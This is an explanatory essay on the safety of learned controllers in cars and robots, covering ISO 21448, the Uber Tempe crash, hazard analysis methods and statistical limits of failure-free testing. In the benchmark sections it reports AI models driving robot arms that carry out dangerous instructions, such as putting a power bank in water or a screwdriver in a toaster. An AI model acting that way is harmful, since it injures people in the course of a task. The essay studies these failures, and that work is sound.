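SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency can be a gap in the specification. ISO's example is an adaptive cruise control that follows too closely because its rule for the distance to the car in front is incomplete. A functional insufficiency can also be a performance insufficiency, which is a technical limit such as a sensor's range, a computer's speed or the force of the brakes.

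An insufficiency causes no harm until a triggering condition activates it. Take a detector that copes badly with people lit from behind:

1. A pedestrian steps out with the low sun behind them. This is the triggering condition.
2. The detector misses the pedestrian. ISO calls a wrong result at this level an output insufficiency.
3. The car does not brake, which is hazardous behaviour.
4. The car hits the pedestrian, unless the driver or the pedestrian reacts in time.

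The sequence can stop at any step. If the car also has a radar that detects the pedestrian, it may brake despite the detector's miss. The detector then has a multiple-point insufficiency, which leads to hazardous behaviour only when combined with a weakness elsewhere.

The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. A driver who switches on a motorway function in a city may directly cause hazardous behaviour, such as the car not responding to a stop sign. A driver who falls asleep while supervising the car doesn't cause its mistakes but can no longer correct them, which ISO calls indirect misuse. Cyberattacks and deliberate abuse fall outside the standard.

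### The SOTIF process

ISO 21448 divides all the scenarios that a vehicle might meet into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. When they discover a hazardous scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and when they make the vehicle handle it safely, it moves to area 1. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* describes the explicit treatment of area 3 as the new part of SOTIF, since it is based on the expectation that a vehicle will meet situations with no examples in its training data.

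The work proceeds in eight steps:

1. Specification. Developers describe the function, its design and the limits they already know about.
2. Hazard evaluation. They identify hazardous behaviours, assess the risks and set an acceptance criterion for the risk that may remain.
3. Analysis. They look for potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and judge whether the vehicle's response to each is acceptable.
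4. Modification. If a response is not acceptable, they improve the system, restrict its use, hand control to the driver or take measures against misuse. They then update the specification.
5. Verification of known scenarios. They test sensing, planning and actuation, and then the integrated system.
6. Exploration of unknown scenarios. They look for new hazardous scenarios, for example on long test drives, and evaluate the risk from those they have not found.
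7. Release. They evaluate all the evidence and recommend for or against release.
8. Monitoring. They watch vehicles in use for SOTIF problems and resolve those that appear.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a learned pedestrian-braking system, describes a process in which developers return to step 4 if too much risk remains after the analysis, after the tests of known scenarios or after the exploration of unknown ones. The process therefore assumes that the first specification will be wrong somewhere, whereas the V-model relies on a complete one.

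Whether developers can leave the loop depends on an acceptance criterion that they set themselves. The criterion expresses the absence of unreasonable risk and need not be a number. One of ISO's examples is a rate of one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. Another compares an unwanted steering movement by a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers can demonstrably control. Developers then choose a validation target to show that they have met the criterion, such as an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour. The standard itself uses the letters X and Y instead of numbers, and choosing Y is a statistical problem that depends on the failure rate to be shown.

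### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own experimental automated driving system, which was in control at the time. The car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) on a lit road at night when the woman walked across, pushing a bicycle, at a point with no pedestrian crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the system's data and from video:

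| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator in the driver's seat looked down, having spent much of the trip glancing at a phone that was streaming a television show. |
| 5.6 s | The system detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle. |
| After 5.6 s | The system kept tracking her and also classified her as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, but did not correctly predict her path. |
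| 1.2 s | The system determined that a collision was imminent, but did not begin emergency braking. |
| About 1 s | The operator looked up. |
| 0.02 s | The operator began to steer. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). |

The system detected the woman early enough for the car to stop. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was roughly 100 metres away from her. A car that brakes at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, needs about 29 metres and three seconds to stop from 45 mph. The system did not use this time to stop because it did not recognise that she would cross the car's path. Fortune (2019) quoted the NTSB's explanation that the design did not include "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", meaning people who cross outside a crossing.

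By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system could no longer prevent the collision by braking within its specified limits. Uber's design ruled out emergency braking that would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to take over. Yet braking at 7 m/s² slows a car by about 16 mph every second. The NTSB found that this design choice increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

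The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. But it described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. It could check recordings of its operators' behaviour but rarely did.

### What each standard would have flagged

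Neither standard formally applied to this car, because both cover vehicles in series production and ISO 21448 did not yet exist. The comparison is still useful because the NTSB examined the causes in detail.

| What went wrong | ISO 26262 alone | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| The design did not consider people outside crossings | Probably missed, because the software could meet its specification | Gap in the specification |
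| The system misclassified the woman and mispredicted her path | Disputed, as with any wrong output from an intact system | Performance insufficiency |
| The design ruled out braking to soften a crash | Probably missed, because this was intended | Hazardous behaviour by design |
| Uber disabled Volvo's safety systems | Probably flagged, as a change to existing safety equipment | Loss of a possible countermeasure |
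| The operator was not watching | Partly flagged, when analysts rated how well a driver could avert harm | Foreseeable indirect misuse |

Engineers using ISO 26262's hazard analysis could easily have identified "the car does not brake for a person ahead" as a malfunction and given it a high ASIL. They would then have checked the brakes, computers and code against their requirements. But investigators found no mechanical defect, the sensors detected the woman, and the system withheld emergency braking as designed.

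The missing requirement could fairly be classed as a systematic fault, since ISO's guide traces such faults to specification problems. Even so, the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 gives nobody a reason to search the specification for missing kinds of pedestrian, because ISO states that the series assumes the intended functionality is safe.

A SOTIF analysis includes that search, and a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk would have been an easy triggering condition to name. The median had a brick feature that looked like a path, along with four signs prohibiting people from crossing, so the city had evidently foreseen that they would try. In a one-day count that June, the city recorded 66 pedestrians on a stretch of about 500 feet (150 metres), although a nearby concert probably raised the number. But crash records listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries there in ten years, so analysts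 who relied on accident data alone could have missed the danger.

The scenario therefore belonged in area 2, among the known hazards. Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If that is right, Uber could have fixed the problem once it had identified it. However, a standard can't make a company look for hazards, and the NTSB found that Uber's test division lacked both risk assessment mechanisms and staff with a background in safety management.

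### Four possible gaps in SOTIF

SOTIF (ISO 21448) corrects the second assumption for road vehicles. A developer who follows it has to ask whether the intended function is safe, not just whether everything works as specified. It is less clear how much the standard helps with learned controllers, and four criticisms of it are worth checking against its text.

The first criticism of SOTIF is that it offers no software methods for neural networks. This is mostly right. The standard organises verification around sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated vehicle, rather than the stages of building a network. ISO's 2021 draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, does devote about six pages of an annex to the implications of machine learning, but the annex is informative, which means that it gives guidance without setting requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 has since covered the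 subject in more detail.

Under ISO 21448, developers set their own acceptance criteria. ISO 26262 gives a fixed target for hardware failures at ASIL D, but ISO 21448 has no equivalent for functional insufficiencies. This is reasonable because one figure could hardly suit both a lane-keeping assistant and a driverless car. The standard limits the choice somewhat by tying unreasonable risk to society's moral concepts and suggesting traffic statistics as a reference. But these statistics vary with the country, roads and drivers a company selects. A company with a weak system has an incentive to select a lenient comparison, so someone independent needs to question the selection.

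SOTIF only partly assumes that every cause is a condition people can name. ISO recognises that insufficiencies can be unknown, and developers can estimate the risk in area 3 by driving or simulating many varied situations without explaining each failure. To reduce that risk, however, they usually have to work out what the failures have in common. If the failures all involve people lit from behind, for example, developers know what to change or where to restrict the car's use. But a network may fail on scattered images that share nothing an engineer can describe.

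ISO's definition of a triggering condition does not solve this problem. In the road-sign example, the triggering condition is whatever circumstance leads to the misidentification. A definition this broad gives every error a triggering condition, but identifying that condition may not help developers prevent the next error. In Tempe, the system gave the same woman three different labels within 5.6 seconds. Calling the triggering condition "a person crossing outside a crossing" explains the missing requirement, but not why the label changed while she was still doing the same thing.

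The last criticism is correct, since the standard covers only road vehicles, but how much this matters for industrial robots depends on what the learned controller does. According to ISO's guide, analysts using IEC 61508 start with the hazards of the equipment and its control system, not just with malfunctions. A robot arm can crush someone while moving exactly as programmed, so a conventional risk assessment already covers harm from its normal movements. A separate safety function can then stop the arm.

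The gap reappears if that safety function relies on a learned detector, such as a camera system that has to stop the arm when a worker comes near. If the network misses a worker crouching behind a box, no part has failed and the PFHD stays the same. Robot builders can use SOTIF's method here by looking for insufficiencies and triggering conditions in the workplace. They would have to develop their own acceptance criteria, because accidents per kilometre mean little for a robot arm that is fixed in place.

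A second edition of ISO 21448 is in preparation, but it is not set to cover robots. ISO's catalogue entry, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, lists it as a newly registered project, again limited to road vehicles in series production. According to *Road vehicles*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, work started on 14 October 2025 and is assigned to ISO's working group on functional safety.

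## Hazards that can be listed in advance

Engineers can specify a safety function only for a hazard they know about, so their list of hazards has to be close to complete by the time the machine goes into use.

### How analysts find hazards

Analysts use methods that require them to ask the same questions about every part of a system. Under ISO 26262, they combine every malfunction with the driving situations the car might be in. For example, unintended full braking is a nuisance in an empty car park but can kill on a wet motorway with a lorry close behind.

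Safety teams often look for malfunctions using guide words from HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method chemical engineers developed for process plants. The team writes down what a step is meant to do, such as pumping ten litres a minute into a tank, and then applies words like "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" to that description. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled robots, places this kind of analysis at the core of functional safety, along with assigning safety integrity levels (SILs).

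In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects of each failure up to the whole machine.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands a controller gives. Analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give a command, to withhold it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or too late. A command can be unsafe even when nothing has broken, so the method also suits SOTIF. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba et al., 2023) uses it to search for triggering conditions.

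ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risk assessment, starts with the machine's limits: its intended use, reasonably foreseeable misuse, the space it needs and the people who will be near it. Analysts then go through every task, from installation to dismantling, with a checklist of hazards such as crushing, burns and electric shock.

All these methods need bounded sets of functions and settings. A system with 20 functions, 8 guide words and 50 situations produces 8,000 questions, which a team can get through by grouping similar ones. Every possible event must fall under some entry in the list, but it doesn't need its own entry. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), for example, sorts triggering conditions for automated driving into five groups: the environment, the infrastructure, interference with communications, other road users, and the vehicle's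 own behaviour. These groups probably cover nearly everything that can happen on a road. But one of them includes "non-standard road participants", and engineers can't tell from that entry who those participants will be or whether a network will recognise them.

### A robot, a kettle and a spoken request

Suppose a kitchen robot runs on a vision-language-action model, and someone asks it to move the kettle to the table. The robot should grip the handle, lift the kettle, carry it upright, set it down and let go. HAZOP guide words produce the following:

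| Guide word | Deviation | Possible harm | What the harm depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The kettle stays where it is | Usually none | Whether it is boiling dry on a stove |
| More | The arm moves too fast or tilts too far | The arm hits someone, or water spills | For the spill: how full and how hot the kettle is |
| Less | The grip is too weak | The kettle falls | Its weight and contents, and who is below |
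| As well as | The power cord comes along | Other things fall off the worktop | What the cord is caught on |
| Part of | The robot lets go above the table | The kettle falls or tips over | Its contents, and who is sitting there |
| Reverse | The kettle moves towards the speaker | A burn or scald | Who is speaking, and whether they expect it |
| Other than | The robot takes a pan of hot oil | A severe burn | What else is in the kitchen |
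| Early | The robot pulls before someone has let go of the handle | A scald | The contents, and whose hand it is |

Of the harms on this list, only the arm hitting someone can happen regardless of what the robot is carrying. The rest depend on the object, its contents or the people in the room.

Analysts use guide words to find departures from the intended action, but the robot may injure someone while doing exactly what it was asked. A toddler at the table may be able to reach the kettle's handle. The speaker may ask the robot to put a plastic electric kettle on a lit stove, or to take a full kettle to "Mia", who is four. The arm's movements may be almost identical in the safe and the dangerous case. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* quotes the roboticist George Pappas making the same point about hot water, which is safe to pour into a mug but not onto someone's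 hand.

STPA arguably covers these cases, because the analyst has to identify when a correctly executed command is dangerous. The kettle may be hot or cold, full or empty, open or closed, and plugged in or not. A child may or may not be nearby, and the destination may be safe or unsafe. These six yes-or-no conditions give 64 combinations, most of which an analyst can quickly dismiss.

Listing every combination of the six conditions works for a kettle, but the robot accepts requests about anything. With 300 household objects, 20 actions and 50 destinations, there are 300,000 possible requests, and 64 combinations for each would make about 19 million cases. The six conditions also wouldn't suit the other objects. For a power bank, it matters that it contains a lithium battery, and for a pear, whether the person eating it is allergic. Analysts would need to know in advance which conditions matter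 for each object, but the analysis was largely supposed to find that out.

ISO 12100 allows a manufacturer to limit a robot's intended use, for instance by excluding hot liquids. But the more a robot can do, the more foreseeable ways there are to misuse it. If it can carry a kettle, people can be expected to ask it to carry a hot one. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, attributes the risks of household robots more to the disorder of homes and to the people who live in them than to the tasks.

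### Estimating what nobody has seen

No method can list the hazards that its users failed to think of, but the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, approximates how often new ones will turn up.

Suppose observers record what kind of situation a robot meets in each hour of work, with "nothing unusual" as one kind. Let pᵢ be the probability that a given hour brings kind i, and suppose that the hours are independent. After N hours, the average chance that the next hour brings a kind nobody has recorded is

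Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

because kind i has to stay away for N hours and then appear. The expected number of kinds recorded exactly once is

Σ N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

because kind i could appear in any one of the N hours and has to stay away in all the others. Dividing this number by N gives the same expression as before, except that the exponent is N − 1, which makes almost no difference when N is large. So if n₁ is the number of kinds recorded exactly once,

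chance that the next hour brings a new kind ≈ n₁ / N.

Observers can estimate the chance of meeting a new kind of hazard without knowing how many kinds exist or how likely each one is. If they recorded 40 kinds exactly once each in 100,000 hours, the chance of a new kind is about 40/100,000 per hour, or 4 in 10,000. At that rate, a new kind appears about every 2,500 hours. The number of kinds seen once depends partly on luck, but 30 or 50 would still give a chance of 3 or 5 in 10,000 per hour.

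SIL 2 allows at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is 400 times lower than the rate of new situations. The two rates can be compared only in scale, because PFHD covers random hardware failures and not every new situation is dangerous. Still, to keep harm from new situations below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the robot would have to handle at least 399 out of every 400 new kinds of situation safely, or 3,999 out of 4,000 to meet the SIL 3 limit. The hazard list can't provide evidence of this because it omits these situations.

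The estimate also depends on what observers count as one kind. If they record "hot container near a child" as a single kind, n₁ falls, even though the robot may recognise a kettle but not a saucepan. Ideally, observers would group two situations only if the controller treats them alike, but nobody can state which situations a neural network treats alike. The estimate also applies only to the conditions in which the data was collected, so an estimate from a hundred kitchens in one city may not hold for kitchens elsewhere.

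### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, makes a related argument about road testing. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and a test that lasts a billion miles. The surprises could come from a few fairly common kinds or from a great many rare ones. Koopman supplies the numbers of kinds and their frequencies, and the Good-Turing estimate can be worked out from them:

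| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | All 100 | About 1,000, or 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Probably none | About 990 |
| New kinds still to come | One per 22 billion miles | One per 1.01 million miles |

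If the developers fix every kind of surprise they saw, the car with few kinds becomes very safe. The other car improves only from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million, by Koopman's calculation. Developers can tell which car they have from the number of kinds seen exactly once, but not from the total number of surprises, which is about the same in both tests.

A distribution has a heavy tail when very many rare events add up to a large share of the total. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies this idea to SOTIF and warns that finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may cost more than any developer can afford, even when all the evidence on known hazards looks good.

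In 2018, Koopman wrote "heavy tail distribution" with a question mark. In the more recent *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman expects one, partly because ordinary things can combine in so many ways. For example, if someone is leaning on a stop sign on a fixed post, a car should stop and then go on. If a road worker is holding the post, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Every element is common in training data, and only the combination is unusual. Koopman also takes robotaxi companies' use of remote assistants as an admission that the cars can't handle every case alone.

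The argument depends on whether each surprise needs its own repair. If one improvement, such as better recognition of people in odd postures, covers a thousand kinds of surprise, they are no harder to handle than a few. Learned controllers are attractive because they generalise to situations outside their training data. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which briefly states the same argument, accepts that developers can use road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations, and that this will help.

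But repairs can fall short even for a hazard that any analyst could have listed, such as a stopped school bus. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. The size of the tail of rare hazards on real roads remains an open question, and developers could help answer it by publishing how many of their surprises occurred only once.

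### Tests on hazards of meaning and context

Analysts wouldn't need to list every dangerous request if the robot itself could recognise the danger. Researchers have tested this ability by asking models to judge a scene and by letting them move a robot.

The ASIMOV benchmark from Google DeepMind belongs to the first group. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced it to test whether models used to control robots can recognize such hazards. The best result, 84.3 per cent agreement with the desired answers, came from a model given written rules generated from data.

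*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the next version, ASIMOV-2.0. It contains 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos based on injury reports from US hospitals, plus 164 images that test whether models respect a robot's physical limits. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3 per cent of the written scenarios on average. The top score fell to 74 per cent when the models had to judge how a proposed action would affect the danger. In the image test, models had to point only to objects that the robot could handle within stated limits, such as a maximum weight. They broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases.

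Those models are more than a year old. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report significant gains in following such limits and in detecting people, and describe how the model halts a humanoid robot when someone comes near. Another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a model that supervises a vision-language-action model. It measures whether the supervisor refuses unsafe actions and asks a human for help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind nevertheless tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work.

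Recognising a hazard is not the same as avoiding it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, compared pairs of tasks that require nearly the same movement, only one of which is dangerous. This separates a robot that declines a task from one that is too clumsy to do it. They trained a vision-language-action model called π₀ on safe tasks only and ran it on a real arm, with harmless substitutes such as a mannequin for the baby. Each figure is the percentage of trials in which the arm completed the task:

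| Dangerous task | Safe version | Dangerous version | Dangerous version after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing a dangerous object to a baby | 89 | 82 | 0 |
| Inserting an object into a power outlet | 33 | 25 | 1 |
| Discarding a cigarette unsafely | 37 | 33 | 0 |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29 | 17 | 1 |
| Throwing away valuables | 42 | 41 | 0 |
| Average | 46.0 | 39.6 | 0.4 |

The arm completed dangerous tasks almost as often as safe ones. The small difference is not evidence of caution, because in simulation π₀ completed 33 per cent of the dangerous tasks but came close to completing 61 per cent.

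Refusal training, in which half of the examples showed the arm backing away from a dangerous request, nearly eliminated the problem and hardly affected the safe tasks. However, the researchers generated the refusals from the same kinds of scenario they tested, so the training covered hazards that somebody had already listed. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs of scenarios that look and sound alike, such as handing different objects to a baby.

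Other tests of these models share that limit. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 66 handwritten base scenarios in 13 hazard categories. In *ROBOSHACKLES*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated hazardous scenes from real robot footage and used further training to reduce one model's rate of unsafe actions from 98.92 to 9.67 per cent. They counted any movement beyond a tiny threshold as unsafe, so a robot that never moved would score perfectly.

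General-purpose AI models can now control robots, and they contain far more knowledge about the world than models trained mainly on robot movements. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on a real two-armed robot using four dangerous instructions, with 20 trials for each. Four of the models usually refused to stab a baby doll. But no model refused more than 5 per cent of the time when told to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster or a power bank in water.

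*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. Some hazards developed during the task, such as a cat jumping into a laundry basket just as the robot was about to put a dumbbell in it. To recognise others, the robot had to remember earlier events, such as moving a hot pan that the user later asked for "in my hands". The share of runs with actual or potential harm ranged from 9 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 77 per cent for Grok 4.7 on the real arm, where each model had only 13 runs.

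Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra, with very different results. Leet and colleagues found that it almost never refused tasks involving the three less obvious hazards. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, its overall harm rate was 11 per cent, so it avoided harm in at least 64 per cent of the runs where it should have refused. The studies used different instruction wording, control software and scoring, so neither result is a fixed property of the model. These figures also can't be converted into failures per hour, because the researchers deliberately chose dangerous tasks.

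Zhu and colleagues then added a fast second model that checked each task, each action and each irreversible step against written safety rules. With this check, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in 276 simulated runs. On the real arm, four of the five models caused none in 13 runs each. These results suggest that models can apply general rules to many cases that nobody has individually listed, which weakens the argument that analysts must foresee everything. But the results fall far short of demonstrating an integrity level, and the caution left some tasks undone. None of the four models safely completed the two tasks of moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife.

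### Few harms from endless causes

A robot builder could object that although the list of situations may be endless, a robot arm can injure someone in only a few ways, such as by hitting or crushing them. Limits on speed, force and distance cap those injuries whether the cause is a misheard instruction, a strange object or a bug.

Engineers can limit the harm from contact with the arm itself without knowing why the arm will move, because the energy of a blow is ½mv², where m is the effective moving mass and v is its speed. Ten kilograms moving at 0.25 m/s carry about 0.3 joules. The limits can be based on what the human body tolerates, and ISO/TS 15066, as Feng and colleagues note, lists such values for force, pressure and energy. The heavy tail of unexpected events matters much less for this kind of harm, because even an unexpected movement can cause only a light bump.

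Once the robot picks something up, the limits cover less:

- A carried knife concentrates the force. If a padded arm presses with 50 newtons on 1 cm² of skin, the pressure is 0.5 N/mm². A blade that touches 1 mm² with the same force produces 50 N/mm², a hundred times more.
- Hot water scalds at any speed. A slow arm spills less, but it can also tip a kettle over someone gently.
- A dropped load leaves the robot's control. A kettle that falls from 0.9 metres lands at about 4.2 m/s, even if the arm never moved faster than 0.25 m/s.

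Some harms involve no contact with the robot. A power bank in water may catch fire, and a robot may bring a pear to someone who is allergic to it. Zhu and colleagues point out that a collision-free path can still end with an electronic device in water.

The builder can extend the limits by treating every load as hot, sharp and heavy, so that the robot keeps its distance from people whenever it holds something. Nobody then has to list the objects. This would prevent most injuries from carried knives and kettles, but the robot could never hand anyone a cup, and it would still put the power bank in the water if asked.

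A factory can solve this more easily by restricting what the robot handles. If a work cell contains only six known plastic parts, none of them hot, sharp or heavy, analysts can list every load, and limits on the arm control most of the other hazards. Analysts cannot make such a list for a household robot that accepts any request.

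## Failure rates that testing can show

The emergency stop described earlier has a calculated failure rate because manufacturers know how often buttons, modules and contactors fail. Nobody has such data for the weights of a neural network, so developers have to run the learned controller and count its failures. They can calculate how long they would have to run it.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a robot fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λn). If λ were exactly 3/n, this probability would be e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. A failure-free test of n hours therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that

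λ < 3/n.

A robot with a failure rate of 3/n or more would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean that a robot that passes has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit.

| Dangerous failures per hour to rule out | Level this would support | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one robot running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ or more | SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years |
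| 10⁻⁶ or more | SIL 2 | 3 million | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁷ or more | SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁸ or more | SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,000 years |

A thousand robots could complete the SIL 3 test in about three and a half years, but only if none of them failed. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test would have to run 58 per cent longer. A robot that only just meets the limit would almost certainly fail the test. A robot would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit to have a 90 per cent chance of passing.

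### Four premises behind the bound

The bound assumes a constant failure rate, although software doesn't wear out and it may seem odd that it has a failure rate at all. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that the randomness comes from the surroundings, which supply the inputs. If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, and K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of a failure within t hours is

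1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

This is the same formula as for a part that breaks at a rate of Kp. A robot that processes ten images a second would need a p below about 3 × 10⁻¹² to stay under 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. However, consecutive images look almost the same, so a robot that misses a person in one may well miss the same person in the next hundred. A million images therefore amount to far fewer than a million independent trials, so testers should count hours or encounters instead.

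The test conditions must also represent real use. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. A robot's failure rate over a million hours in tidy warehouses may therefore reveal little about its failure rate in cluttered ones.

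The software has to stay the same throughout the test, because a repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to rule this out is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. Retraining a network raises the same problem.

Finally, testers have to notice every dangerous failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows how hard this can be, using the example of a runtime monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary, and somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to find out. Many logs also record that the monitor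 failed without recording whether it missed a danger or braked for no reason. Salako and Muhammad found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to be cautious.

### Why engineers never certified software this way

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before learned controllers. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a flight computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers with one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

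Butler and Finelli also examined shortcuts, including repairing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In an experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. It would take that long because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones, a pattern similar to Koopman's heavy tail. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

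Running the tests faster than real time helps only with slow systems. A flight computer has to process ten or more inputs a second, which may already take most of its capacity and leave little room to speed up the tests. Another shortcut was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions failed independently, each with a probability of one in a million per input, the vote would fail about three times in 10¹² inputs. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

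Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief about the failure rate as evidence arrives. For an observer with no prior knowledge, t hours without a failure give only an even chance of another t hours without one. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion hours without a failure must either observe a billion such hours first or start with a strong belief that the system is safe.

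The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no failure rate for software, because no method of estimating one deserved enough confidence. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also includes a caveat about how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. Under more cautious British guidelines for nuclear plants, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

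In place of test evidence, assessors accepted a disciplined development method, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it. The expected probability that the next project also succeeds is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

If all eight of a developer's earlier systems met their targets, the estimated chance that the new system will miss its target is still 10 per cent. Even this estimate is optimistic, because few developers can show that their earlier systems met such targets.

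Good practice is an even weaker substitute for test evidence when the controller is learned. Littlewood and Strigini's examples of good practice include keeping designs simple and making only small changes to a trusted design. A network with billions of weights is not simple, and developers can't easily confine the effects of retraining. Salay and Czarnecki's scores also show that many of the prescribed verification methods no longer apply. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) conclude that evidence from operation is even more important for machine learning, because most established ways to gain assurance are ruled out.

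### How far a car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

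Developers need many more miles to measure the rate than to bound it, because they have to wait for deaths to occur. With x deaths, the estimate is uncertain by about 1.96/√x, so a precision of 20 per cent requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

| Question | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rate at most this high, if none occur? | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
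| What is the rate, to within 20 per cent? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Are the cars better than people, if they are in fact 20 per cent better? | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a 20 per cent risk that the test misses a real improvement. Smaller improvements take many more miles to demonstrate. If the cars were only 5 per cent better than people at avoiding deaths, the test would take 215 billion miles.

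### What Waymo's record settles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of average human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
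| With a serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
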